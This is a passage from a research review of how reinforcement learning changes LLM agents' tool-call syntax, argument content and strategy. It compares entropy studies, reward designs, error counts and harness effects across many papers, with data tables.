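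The uncertainty about arguments seems to have been useful. The agent that had learned to predict tool results solved fewer tasks than the standard agent on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but more with sixteen attempts at each (27.0% against 23.6%). One task that only this agent solved was to boot a disk image in an emulator. The standard agent's attempts used the default memory of 128 MiB, which was too little. The successful attempt changed one launch setting at a time, including the memory, until the image booted. The outcome depended on the content of the arguments, though trying the settings one by one is arguably a strategy.

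Adding randomness at every token did not have the same effect. The standard agent solved no additional tasks when the researchers raised its sampling temperature until its overall entropy matched the other agent's.

### Uncertainty rises after a tool result

Agents also become more uncertain about their next tokens just after a tool returns a result. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured token entropy in agents that used a search engine and agents that used a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, to a higher level than during the agent's initial reasoning. Search results raised it more than Python output did. They attribute the rise to tool results being different from the text the model would have written itself, and the larger rise after searches to search results containing informative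 prose, whereas Python often returns just a number.

In the log example, these would be the tokens right after the search returns 0, when the agent accepts the result or decides to look further. If Verma's correlation holds for agents, reinforcement learning should change these tokens the most. That is a prediction, because Dong and colleagues measured uncertainty within a run, not the change from training. Some of the entropy may also come from wording, because an agent can summarise a page of search results in many ways, most of which lead to the same next action.

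Dong and colleagues built a training method, ARPO, on this observation, and its results indirectly support the prediction. When entropy rises enough after a tool result, ARPO starts several continuations from that point instead of sampling only complete rollouts. It outperformed methods that sample whole rollouts while using half as many tool calls in training. This suggests that the choices after a tool result are worth exploring, but it doesn't show which tokens the training changed.

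### Confident tokens can still decide the reward

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *ResT*. They argue that structured, low-entropy tokens such as tool names and parameters largely determine the reward in tool use. Their training method, ResT, therefore gives the most weight at first to the types of token with the lowest average entropy, and raises the weight of reasoning tokens as training proceeds.

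Their reward makes this conclusion almost inevitable. They split each trajectory into single steps and compare the model's call at each step with a reference call. The call score combines the overlap in tool names, the overlap in argument names and the number of argument values that match exactly. A separate term rewards correct format, but nothing directly rewards the reasoning before the call. For the call to `run_shell` in the log example, the tool name, the argument name `command` and the search command would each be worth a third of the call score. An otherwise correct call with the wrong file path would get two thirds, and so would a command that did the same job with its flags in a different order.

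With a pure outcome reward, tool names and arguments still matter, but a token can be essential for success without changing much in training. If every rollout spells a tool name correctly, the spelling creates no difference in reward to learn from, and near-certain tokens get only small updates on average. Lin and colleagues prove that the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits has an expected squared size of at most 1 − e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. This bound is close to zero when the model is nearly certain. Most of the change can therefore occur in high-entropy tokens even when low-entropy tokens determine the reward.

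A tool name may also have low entropy only because the model already chose the tool in the preceding reasoning. Suppose that after the search returns 0, the original model writes "the log may have been compressed" 30% of the time, and the trained model does so 80% of the time. After that sentence, both models make a call to list the directory with probability 0.99. Training therefore raises the share of runs that list the directory this way from about 30% to 79%. But a token-by-token comparison finds the change only in the reasoning, because both models give the call the same probability once that sentence is written.

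Lin and colleagues tested how much the reasoning tokens contribute by excluding them from the training updates. The table gives accuracy on API-Bank, a benchmark of tool calls in dialogues.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | GRPO | ResT without updates on reasoning | Full ResT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 47.6% | 63.7% | 63.0% | 65.0% |
| 4B | 66.3% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 68.7% |
| 8B | 63.3% | 66.5% | 66.3% | 70.7% |

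Including the reasoning tokens in training added 2 to 4 points, even though the reward never scored them. But the smallest model gained more than 15 points without training on them. When the reward scores the call and the model starts weak, most of the improvement can apparently come from training on the call's tokens. The smallest model's reasoning may have changed too, since all tokens depend on the same weights.

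It also doesn't follow that training should concentrate on the tokens that change most. Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when Meng and colleagues gave extra weight to the tokens whose probabilities were shifting most, and to 44.9% when they gave it to those shifting least.

### A map for tool trajectories

Measuring how much of the change is in syntax and how much is in strategy would require the same before-and-after comparison on real tool trajectories, with every token assigned to one of the four layers. In July 2026, Verma left the tool-agent version of the entropy map to future work. Zhang and colleagues came close to this comparison. They ran terminal trajectories through each supervised checkpoint and the agent trained from it, and computed the KL divergence at the agent's own tokens. But they report a single average for each agent, which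 combines closing braces, file paths and decisions.

A useful study of which tokens change would start from a supervised checkpoint, reward only the outcome, and put tool names and the tokens that open a call in their own categories. It would also have to report the probability of a malformed token separately from the average divergence, because an agent that makes fifty calls per task can fail from a change too small to stand out in the average.

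## How do tool-using agents behave before and after reinforcement learning?

Five recent studies compared agents' behavior on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Strategy changed in all five, though only slightly in one. The studies contain much less information about syntax, and the clearest syntactic change occurred in a model that had no supervised fine-tuning for its task.

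Unlike in the token-by-token comparisons, each agent here continues from the results of its own actions, so the counts also reflect how training changes the situations it encounters.

### Agents choose different tools

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on everyday tasks such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. The model learned inside existing harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. They first fine-tuned it on 892 successful trajectories from a stronger model (SFT), then applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 343 tasks with automatic checks of the result. They compared 100 trajectories from each checkpoint on ClawEval, a benchmark of similar tasks.

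In the ZeroClaw harness, the share of calls that went to the general-purpose shell fell from 22.6% to 13.9%. Calls to dedicated tools for particular services made up the difference. Both kinds of call can be well formed, so this is a change of strategy.

Part of the fall could reflect a higher success rate, because successful attempts used the shell less even before reinforcement learning. But the shell's share also fell within successful attempts, from 13.2% to 5.6%. Unless the agent was now succeeding at different kinds of task, it had changed its choice of tools.

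In the Codex harness, the agent's strategy changed after reinforcement learning. It more often read back what it had just written, for instance by listing the tasks after creating one, and more often used every service that a task required.

Error recovery also improved, though it remained the agent's weakest ability. Yu and colleagues define it as the share of attempts with at least one failed command that still solve the task. This share tends to rise whenever an agent gets better at the tasks, even if it handles errors no better. The success rate in this harness rose from 21.1% to 32.5%, so the higher error recovery score is only weak evidence that the agent got better at repairing mistakes.

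The researchers also measured syntax as the share of attempts that did not end because of a malformed call. They don't mention this measure when they discuss what reinforcement learning improved.

### More tool errors, but probably not more broken syntax

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) published more detailed counts for an 8-billion-parameter coding agent in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on bug-fixing trajectories, then trained it on short Python problems with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares rollouts for the same task. A rollout received a reward of 1 if its code passed the tests, and 0 if the code failed, the agent ran out of time, or the harness couldn't parse its output.

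They then ran both checkpoints three times on 100 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The last row of the table is calculated from their averages.

| Average per attempt | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 | +31% |
| Tool responses | 18.5 | 24.6 | +33% |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 | +48% |
| Errors per response | 31.6% | 35.8% | +4.1 points |
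| Errors per call | 18.8% | 21.5% | +2.7 points |

There are more calls than responses, apparently because the agent can send several commands at once and get one response. The paper describes the 31.6% and 35.8% as error rates per call, but they match the number of errors per response.

Two thirds of the increase in errors per attempt came from the agent giving 33% more responses, and the rest came from its higher error rate. At the old error rate, the agent would have made about 7.8 errors per attempt with that many responses.

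Most of these errors were probably well-formed commands that failed when they ran, although the paper's term for them, "broken tool calls", suggests bad syntax. If errors were independent, an agent with 18.5 responses per attempt and an error rate of 31.6% would complete an attempt without any errors about once in a thousand tries. If the errors had been parsing failures that reduced the reward to zero, training could hardly have worked, but the average reward during training was about 0.5.

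Failed commands fall under argument content, but a higher rate of them doesn't necessarily mean the agent writes worse commands. Programmers cause errors on purpose when they reproduce a bug, and they see more failures when they run tests more often. The count may also include some malformed calls, so it can't show that syntax stayed the same.

Raoof and colleagues also trained the same checkpoint on freelance-style tasks. They used GPT-5 to compare 30 pairs of attempts from before and after training, and it rated the trained agent's attempt better in 22 of them. In some of its strongest judgments, GPT-5 described the original checkpoint as stuck in loops of malformed tool arguments, which the trained agent avoided. Avoiding these loops would be a change in syntax or in argument content, depending on what was malformed. But descriptions of selected attempts are much weaker evidence than a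 count of malformed arguments.

The agent trained on Python problems improved mainly by finishing more attempts. Its success rate on the software bugs rose from 19% to 33%, but its average score fell from 0.652 to 0.541 among attempts that ended with a score rather than a timeout or another failure. Dividing the success rates by these averages gives the share of attempts that ended with a score, which rose from about 29% to 61%. The average probably fell because the newly finished attempts were on harder tasks, as the paper suggests. The agent also changed its strategy, declaring its task complete about 1.2 times per attempt, up from 0.6.

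### Invalid outputs fall when the agent starts without fine-tuning

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) did count invalid outputs. Their agents play NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, through text. In the "mixed" version, an agent can choose either a primitive, which is a single game command such as a step east, or one of 78 skills, which are short programs such as `explore` that carry out many commands.

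Training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had general instruction tuning but no supervised fine-tuning on the game. It used Proximal Policy Optimization with a reward for increases in the game score and no reward term for format. If the model failed to put a valid action inside the required tags, the software substituted a default action and sent the model a message that its output was invalid.

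| Mixed agent | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primitives as a share of all calls | 33.3% | 32.0% |
| Median share of primitives per episode | 32.9% | 20.2% |
| Median share of skills per episode | 41.1% | 77.7% |

The first row weights every call equally, so long episodes dominate it, whereas the medians describe a typical episode. After training, the typical episode used fewer primitives, but some long episodes must still have used many.

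The two medians add up to 74% before training and 98% after. The remainder suggests that invalid outputs fell from about a quarter of a typical episode to a few per cent, although medians of different quantities need not add up to 100%. The drop is a large change in syntax, since an output counted as invalid if it lacked the tags or named an action that didn't exist.

The drop in invalid outputs explains only part of the increase in skill use, although Cupiał and colleagues attribute the increase to it. If the invalid outputs had disappeared and the valid ones had kept their proportions, skills would have risen to about 56% of a typical episode. Even if every invalid output had been a failed attempt to use a skill, the share would have reached only about 67%. The agent's preference between skills and primitives therefore seems to have changed too. It came to rely on a few useful skills, especially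 exploring, descending stairs, fighting and opening doors.

These results count against the strict reading, on which syntax never changes without a format reward. They are compatible with the conditional reading, because no earlier training had made this model's syntax reliable. The reward also differed from a pure outcome reward because the agent earned points throughout the game. Each invalid output wasted one of the 16 decisions in a training rollout, so the agent had a fairly direct incentive to avoid it. The researchers fine-tuned another version on a stronger model's games before reinforcement learning, but their analysis of action types doesn't cover it.

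### Picking tools and putting them in order

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a narrower version of the claim in *Beyond ReAct*. They conclude that SFT teaches a model to select the right tools, and that reinforcement learning is crucial for connecting them correctly. Before any tool runs, their models write a complete plan as a graph, in which each node is a tool and each edge shows that one tool depends on another.

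The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 3,000 examples and then applied GRPO, with 787 examples for training and testing. The reward deducted 10 points for invalid JSON or a circular plan, and 2 for a plan with disconnected parts. Otherwise, it scored how well the plan's edges matched those of a reference plan, with a bonus for an exact match. Because this reward directly targeted both syntax and order, the experiment can't show which of them a reward based only on outcomes would change.

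The table shows the results on 500 hard tasks. The F1 score is 1 if the model includes everything in the reference plan and nothing else.

| Model | Tools, F1 | Order, F1 | Exactly correct plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 0.889 → 0.887 | 0.595 → 0.597 | 21.3% → 21.8% |
| 4B | 0.906 → 0.896 | 0.627 → 0.621 | 24.1% → 25.9% |
| 8B | 0.910 → 0.904 | 0.657 → 0.659 | 29.5% → 31.9% |

The fine-tuned models were much better at selecting tools than at ordering them. But reinforcement learning barely changed the order score, and lowered it for the 4-billion-parameter model. On easy tasks, though, the order score rose for all three models, by less than 0.01 each. The share of exactly correct plans rose in every comparison, though on hard tasks the largest model produced only 12 more such plans out of 500.

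The more noticeable change on hard tasks was that all the models left out more of the necessary tools after reinforcement learning. The largest model included 89.6% of them before training and 87.3% after, while the share of its chosen tools that were correct rose from 92.5% to 93.7%, so it chose fewer tools overall. Reinforcement learning therefore changed which tools the models chose at least as much as the order they put them in.

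### Fine-tuning can change strategy more than reinforcement learning does

In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations from collections of files. They used about 3,000 tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.5 for SFT and about 1,000 other tasks for GRPO. They measured the model before training and after each stage, so their study shows what each stage contributed.

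During reinforcement learning, another model scored the finished file against a list of requirements. The researchers did not penalize tool errors because they did not want to favor particular ways of using tools. They evaluated all three versions on the 220 tasks of GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. The error rate in the table is calculated from their averages.

| Measure | Original model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
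| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps with tool calls per task | 6.7 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Tool errors per task | 2.88 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| Errors per step | 43% | 42% | 39% |
| Tasks with a finished file | 86.8% | 78.2% | 90.9% |
| Agent checks the finished file | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Agent writes the file despite an unfixed error | 55.0% | 16.0% | 11.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed strategy by far the most. The original model typically looked briefly at the files and wrote something plausible, while the fine-tuned model explored the files at length and almost always checked its work. Reinforcement learning kept that behaviour but shortened it. Almost all of the reduction in successful steps was in computation, which fell from 11.9 to 7.3 steps per task. Reading the source files stayed at 3.4 steps, and writing rose from 2.3 to 2.7.

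Errors fell after reinforcement learning, again mostly because the agents took fewer steps, which explains nearly three quarters of the drop. The paper's definition of an error includes outputs such as a missing file or a traceback, the message Python prints when a program crashes. Most of these errors come from calls that parsed and ran, so they concern the content of the arguments. The code itself also changed. Programs that caught an error and silently carried on appeared in 0.9% of tasks, down from 4.1%.

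As with the coding agent, the overall score rose from 45.3% after SFT to 51.0% after reinforcement learning, largely because the agent finished more often. If a missing file scores zero, the average score per finished file fell from about 58% to 56%. But on the tasks that both versions finished, the later version's file won more comparisons than it lost. The agent's work on the same tasks had apparently improved, while the average now included harder tasks.

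The table below sorts the changes from all five studies by layer. It combines the two syntax layers because the count of invalid outputs does not distinguish between them.

| Layer | Study | Change with reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tags, call structure and names | Cupiał and colleagues | Far fewer invalid outputs, from a start without SFT |
| Argument content | Raoof and colleagues | Errors per response up from 31.6% to 35.8% |
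| Argument content | Pan and colleagues | Errors per step down from 42% to 39%; less code that hides errors |
| Strategy | Yu and colleagues | Fewer shell calls, more checking, wider use of the required services |
| Strategy | Cupiał and colleagues | More skills in a typical episode |
| Strategy | Raoof and colleagues | 31% more calls, twice as many attempts that end with a score |
| Strategy | Pan and colleagues | 15% fewer steps, more finished files |
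| Strategy | Wei and colleagues | Slightly fewer tools in plans for hard tasks |

For the two agents with error counts, the rate of failed commands changed proportionally less than the amount of tool use. That fits the view that reinforcement learning largely preserves an agent's ability to carry out individual steps. But the content of the commands can change a lot even when the failure rate is stable, since the agent may be attempting different things.

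### Training doesn't always make agents more efficient

The common view also holds that reinforcement learning makes agents more efficient, and an early result supported it. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, and the model's responses became about 40% shorter. A few lines of code can replace a long written calculation, so using a tool more can shorten a response.

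Later agents have changed in both directions.

| Agent | Change in length |
| --- | --- |
| *ReTool*, mathematics with Python | About 40% shorter responses |
| Pan and colleagues, office files | 15% fewer steps |
| Raoof and colleagues, trained on Python problems | 31% more calls, 29% more tokens |
| Raoof and colleagues, trained on freelance-style tasks | 8% fewer calls, 1% more tokens |

The last row shows that the answer can also depend on whether we count calls, turns or tokens. That agent made fewer calls and took 11% fewer turns, but used about the same number of tokens, so the average turn became longer. Call counts are even less informative for NetHack skills, because a single call can carry out many moves.

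An outcome reward does not directly favor short attempts. GRPO reinforces long attempts if they are more common among successes than among failures, and short attempts if they are.

Whether reinforcement learning makes an agent's attempts longer or shorter depends partly on how the agent fails. Extra work helps an agent that usually gives up too early, but if it usually repeats itself without progress, its successful attempts will tend to be the short ones. Raoof and colleagues suggest that their Python problems rewarded persistence, because the average reward stayed near 0.5 and the agent could improve only by working through a problem more thoroughly. On freelance-style tasks, the original checkpoint was more inclined to work aimlessly. On one financial research task, it took 113 turns and the trained agent took 12.

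However, some of the difference in direction between these two runs may come from the evaluation. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, yet that checkpoint averaged 0.63 self-correcting phrases per attempt in one comparison and 19.7 in the other. The researchers must therefore have measured the two runs on different tasks, apparently software bugs for one and financial research for the other. Their explanation still has some support, because conversations also grew longer during training on Python problems.

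The paper's main text describes a "compact explore, patch, and submit policy" for that run, which is easy to misread because the measurements show more calls, turns and tokens. Both can be true, of different attempts, since GPT-5 judged the trained agent's attempt to be shorter or to use fewer calls in 8 of 30 pairs.

Limits on rollout length also matter. Pan and colleagues allowed at most 40 turns in training, and their fine-tuned agent averaged 39 steps on GDPval. If the training tasks took about as many steps, many rollouts would have reached the limit without producing a file and earned no reward, which would strongly favor shorter work. Raoof and colleagues set only a 30-minute time limit, with no limit on turns, which left their agent more room to take extra turns.

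Late in the run, the agent's attempts grew too long. Roughly 80% timed out and average reward fell from about 0.51 to 0.14, so the final checkpoint had to come from before this collapse. A timeout gets zero reward, which should discourage very long attempts. But a group in which every rollout times out has no effect on the update, which may be one reason the agent didn't recover.

The starting checkpoint also matters. In *PRIOR*, the same recipe increased or decreased tool use depending on the checkpoint. An agent that has learned to explore at length has more tool calls to cut than one that rarely uses tools.

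Efficiency gains are little evidence of what outcome rewards do alone if training also penalizes wasted or repeated turns, as it did in Guo and colleagues' work and in Yao and colleagues' full recipe.

### The harness affects the result

All these comparisons depend on the harness, the software around the model. Yu and colleagues ran the same checkpoints on the same benchmark in four harnesses.

| Harness | Success after SFT | Success after reinforcement learning | Gain |
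| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct-style loop | 36.2% | 45.1% | 8.9 points |
| ZeroClaw | 44.5% | 48.5% | 4.0 points |
| OpenClaw | 16.7% | 20.9% | 4.2 points |
| Codex | 21.1% | 32.5% | 11.4 points |

The measured benefit of reinforcement learning was almost three times as large in Codex as in ZeroClaw, so a researcher who tested only one could reach quite a different conclusion about how much the training had changed.

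Changing the harness can also change which layer an error is counted in. ZeroClaw lets developers register the benchmark's tools directly, so a misspelled tool name is a syntax error. In OpenClaw and Codex, the model reads instructions for the same tools and calls them through the shell, so the misspelling is part of a shell command and counts as an error in argument content. Switching from ZeroClaw to either of them would therefore lower the count of syntax errors even if the model made the same mistake.

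Prompts and chat templates create similar problems. A chat template converts a conversation into the tokens the model reads, including the markers around tool calls. A model may write calls reliably with the template it learned and much less reliably with another. On the 100 software bugs, the original Qwen3-8B model solved 5.3% in the harness that Raoof and colleagues used for training, but 13.7% in the best harness they tried. Comparing an untrained model in an unfamiliar format with a trained model in the format it was trained in therefore can't separate learning the task from learning the format.

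Harnesses also differ in how they treat malformed calls. The NetHack software substitutes a default action and lets the game continue. Yu and colleagues count a malformed call only if it ends the attempt, which excludes any that the agent gets a chance to correct. In training, they also discard rollouts that end in a harness crash. If their software treated a disconnection caused by a malformed call as a crash, reinforcement learning would never penalize that call.

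Few studies report parsing failures separately from commands that run and fail, and a combined error rate can hide a serious problem. If malformed calls had risen from 0.1% to 2% of the coding agent's tool responses, the increase would have fit within the four-point rise in its overall error rate. But with 24.6 responses per attempt, and assuming errors are independent, the share of attempts containing at least one malformed call would have risen from about 2% to about 39%.

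## When does reinforcement learning teach or repair syntax?

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) counted invalid calls separately from commands that ran and failed. In two of its agents, reinforcement learning removed almost all invalid calls within 30 training steps. However, the reward penalized invalid calls directly, so these results don't show what rewarding outcomes alone would have done.

### Invalid calls almost disappear

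K2-Horizon is a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The K2 Team used a variant of GRPO to train separate copies of its 375-billion-parameter model for different kinds of work, then merged the copies' weights. The starting checkpoint had not gone through a separate SFT stage, but its earlier training included many agent trajectories, with tools and calls written in nine combinations of formats.

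| Agent | Rollouts with an invalid call | Malformed calls | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | 32.2% → 0.10% | 0.56 → 0.001 per rollout | 69.3% → 80.3% |
| Search | 28.6% → 0.73% | 0.262 → 0.004 per rollout | 55.4% → 61.8% |
| Tool use | Almost none | 81 in 4.74 million calls | 47.3% → 53.0% |

An invalid call here is either malformed or hallucinated. Nearly all of the improvement in syntax came before step 20 for the search agent and before step 30 for the knowledge-work agent.

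Neither agent achieved this by giving up on tools. The knowledge-work agent's turns per rollout fell from 20.0 to 14.1, far too little to explain a 500-fold drop in malformed calls. The search agent's rollouts became longer, mainly because they contained more retrieved text.

The search agent also couldn't rely on memorized tool names, because the trainers varied the names of tools and arguments from task to task. Its hallucinated calls fell from 0.432 to 0.006 per rollout, so it probably got better at copying names from the list of declared tools.

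The K2 Team subtracted a penalty for malformed, hallucinated and repeated calls. The penalty applied to every knowledge-work rollout that contained such a call, but to search and tool-use rollouts only if they otherwise succeeded. The task rewards in the table exclude these penalties. With them included, the knowledge-work agent's reward rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, so about half of that gain came from avoiding penalties.

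The evidence that training improved the search agent's syntax is much stronger than the evidence that it improved search. The agent's task reward excludes rollouts that ran out of context, and the share of these truncated rollouts rose from 14.3% to 22.4%. If truncated rollouts count as failures, the reward rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%.

Even a small penalty for malformed calls can have a large effect in GRPO. Suppose all eight rollouts for a task succeed, but two contain a malformed call. Under a pure outcome reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the trainer subtracts 0.3 from the rewards of the two flawed rollouts, they get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58. Subtracting 0.01 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The penalty works only if the trainer doesn't discard groups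 in which every rollout succeeds.

The tool-use agent made only about one malformed call in 58,500, so there was almost no syntax to repair. The K2 Team attributes this to a tool interface constrained by a schema and to a starting model that already wrote its calls correctly. Because of the schema, this agent is weak evidence that syntax stays reliable during training without such a constraint.

### Rewarding correct answers may not be enough

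In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems with tools that run Python code. They compared six rewards, some of which included a term for error-free calls. Whenever the reward included this term, the rate of invalid calls quickly fell to nearly zero. When only correct answers were rewarded, the rate stayed unstable, and adding a reward for closely matching a stronger model's calls didn't stabilize it.

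Their definition of "invalid" includes calls that parsed but raised an error when run, so the result combines syntax errors with errors in argument content. It still suggests that training with an outcome reward can leave the error rate high.

A rollout earns the reward for valid calls if none of its calls fails, so a rollout with no calls also earns it. When Choi and colleagues added only this reward to the outcome reward, the model drifted toward avoiding tools, as it did with the outcome reward alone. It scored 8.6% on questions that require retrieval, compared with 18.2% for the outcome reward alone.

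Many trainers penalize syntax errors directly instead of relying on the outcome reward to correct them. *T²PO* (2026) describes missing and duplicated tags as frequent early in reinforcement learning, and subtracts a fixed penalty for them. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a call to a hallucinated tool or badly formed JSON gets a reward of −1 and ends the rollout immediately.

An outcome reward may fail to remove errors because the agent learns to recover from them instead. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, observed this with errors of content. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, then compared its next action with the original model's in the same situations. On multi-turn programming tasks, the trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of ordinary situations, but in 67.3% of those where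 the researchers had inserted an error at the previous step. During training, the average quality of single steps fell while the reward for whole rollouts rose. If the same happens with syntax, an agent may only get better at retrying malformed calls, unless retries set it back, as they did the NetHack agent.

### How to score a single call

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) were among the first to apply reinforcement learning to general tool calling without prior SFT on tool use. In *ToolRL*, they trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on 4,000 examples. They split longer dialogues into single steps, so the reward depends on how one output compares with a reference answer, not on completing a whole task.

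The format reward is 1 if all the required tags appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward is

R_correct = 6 · (R_max / S_max) − 3

R_max is the points the model's calls earn when matched as well as possible with the reference calls, and S_max is the most they could earn. The calls earn up to one point for overlap in tool names. For each reference call, they earn up to one more point for overlap in argument names, plus one point for each argument value that matches exactly.

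*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a binary reward instead. The model, Tool-N1, receives 1 if its reasoning and call are inside the right tags and the call matches the reference in tool name and every argument. Otherwise, it receives 0. The order of the arguments doesn't matter, because the scorer parses the call before comparing it.

The table shows both rewards for the `run_shell` call in the log example, where S_max is 3, assuming that a call the scorer can't parse earns no points for correctness.

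| Output | Format | Correctness | ToolRL total | Tool-N1 reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct call | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong file path | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| `shell_run` instead of `run_shell` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Missing brace | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Missing closing tag | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

ToolRL penalizes a broken call more than a wrong file path, so its reward most strongly discourages errors that prevent parsing. The binary reward scores all four errors the same, and neither reward is a pure outcome reward.

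### What these rewards taught

Qian and colleagues tested their models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls.

| Model | Original | SFT on 4,000 examples | SFT on 400, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 40.9% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 58.4% |
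| Llama 3.2, 3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 44.1% |

GRPO alone did best for all three Qwen models, while SFT matched it for Llama. Models that began with SFT earned higher rewards in training but usually did worse on the benchmark, which Qian and colleagues attribute to memorization.

These scores measure whether the whole call is right, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better syntax, but some of it probably did. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy on one set of synthetic test calls was 16.0% at first. SFT on 400 examples raised it to 65.1%, and GRPO alone raised it to 78.0%. Since so few examples helped so much, the model had probably failed mostly because it didn't know the required format. The format reward also rose mostly in the first 30 steps, much like the repair of syntax in *K2-Horizon*.

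Part of Tool-N1's improvement may also have come from learning a format. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 84.8% on parts of BFCL. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 77.0% in one of the paper's comparisons and 67.5% in another, so the improvement is either 7.9 or 17.3 points. If the unfamiliar prompt with its required tags caused the lower score, more than half of the 17.3-point improvement could have come from getting used to that prompt.

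The two papers report opposite results on partial credit. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that their binary reward beat two versions with partial credit, which scored 83.7% and 82.6%. When Qian and colleagues gave credit for correctness only if all the calls were exactly right, the smallest Qwen model fell from 46.2% to 36.7% and Llama from 44.1% to 36.0%, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less than two points.

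The starting model's ability may explain much of this disagreement. A weak model rarely gets everything right, so a binary reward gives it little to learn from. Consistent with this, Tool-N1's binary reward did little to improve models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

Partial credit didn't always matter for syntax, though. Without it, the smallest Qwen model was almost as accurate on the synthetic calls (76.4%, down from 78.0%), but when no available tool was relevant, it correctly made no call just 12.2% of the time, down from 56.4%. Llama's accuracy on the synthetic calls fell from 74.4% to 52.0%, while its rate of correctly making no call changed little. Removing partial credit therefore mainly affected strategy in the Qwen model and the calls themselves in Llama.

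### Which stage should teach syntax?

If both stages can teach a model to write calls, the choice between them depends on cost and on how well the training carries over to new tools. Zhang, Dong and colleagues compared the stages using the same 5,518 examples and found almost no difference. SFT on examples with reasoning scored 82.7%, reinforcement learning scored 83.2%, and splitting the data evenly between the two also scored 83.2%.

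*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* is a broader study, with three training datasets and six model sizes. Its GRPO reward weighted format at 0.2, the tool name at 0.3 and the arguments at 0.5. Its SFT used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

When the training and test data came from the same dataset, SFT was best in 15 of 18 comparisons and GRPO in 2. On the xLAM dataset, for example, SFT raised the smallest model's score from 66.0% to 85.6%, while GRPO raised it to 79.2%. When models were tested on other datasets, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 comparisons, SFT in 19 and the combination in 6, but GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one point.

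In 18 of the 54 transfer comparisons, the model had trained on a mixture of all three datasets, so the test data wasn't really new to it. Of the other 36, GRPO won 25 outright and SFT won 8, with an average lead for GRPO of about 1.4 points. GRPO's advantage is therefore more consistent than in the overall count, but still small.

The average also hides large differences in both directions:

| Model size | Trained on | Tested on | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
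| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | Glaive | xLAM | 68.1% | 43.5% | 72.8% |
| 4B | ToolACE | xLAM | 76.6% | 75.5% | 41.4% |

These collapses do not show that syntax broke. The study counts an answer as correct only if it reproduces all the reference calls. More than half of the xLAM examples require several calls at once, whereas the right response in most Glaive and ToolACE examples is to make no call. A model that learned to call tools less often would lose accuracy on xLAM even if every call it made were well formed.

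So the study shows that SFT teaches calls effectively in a known setting, but not that it is better at teaching syntax in particular. SFT also uses much less computation per example than GRPO. If a model can't yet write calls reliably in the required format, a short SFT warm-up is the obvious starting point, and Choi and colleagues recommend one.

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a similar division, except that reinforcement learning teaches valid call arguments as well as strategy. SFT teaches the model to format calls correctly and perform basic tool use.

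SFT doesn't reliably produce good syntax if its data is poor. The K2 Team's early training data contained calls to undeclared tools and names that didn't match the declarations, and the resulting model often hallucinated calls. In another case, the chat template left out the field names of an airline-booking tool, so the model sometimes wrote `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`. Fixing the template raised accuracy on single-turn BFCL tasks from 74.7% to 77.0%. Reinforcement learning might also have reduced such errors, but only by training the model to guess field names that the prompt should have included.

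### Repairs may not carry over to another format

The K2 Team also tested its model in Terminus-2, a terminal harness it had not used in either earlier training or reinforcement learning. The model must respond with a JSON object containing the next commands, and the harness rejects any response it can't parse.

| Stage | Rejected responses per attempt | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.49 | 37.8% |
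| After reinforcement learning and merging | 3.26 | 46.1% |
| After later SFT, including trajectories from this harness | 0.11 | 70.2% |

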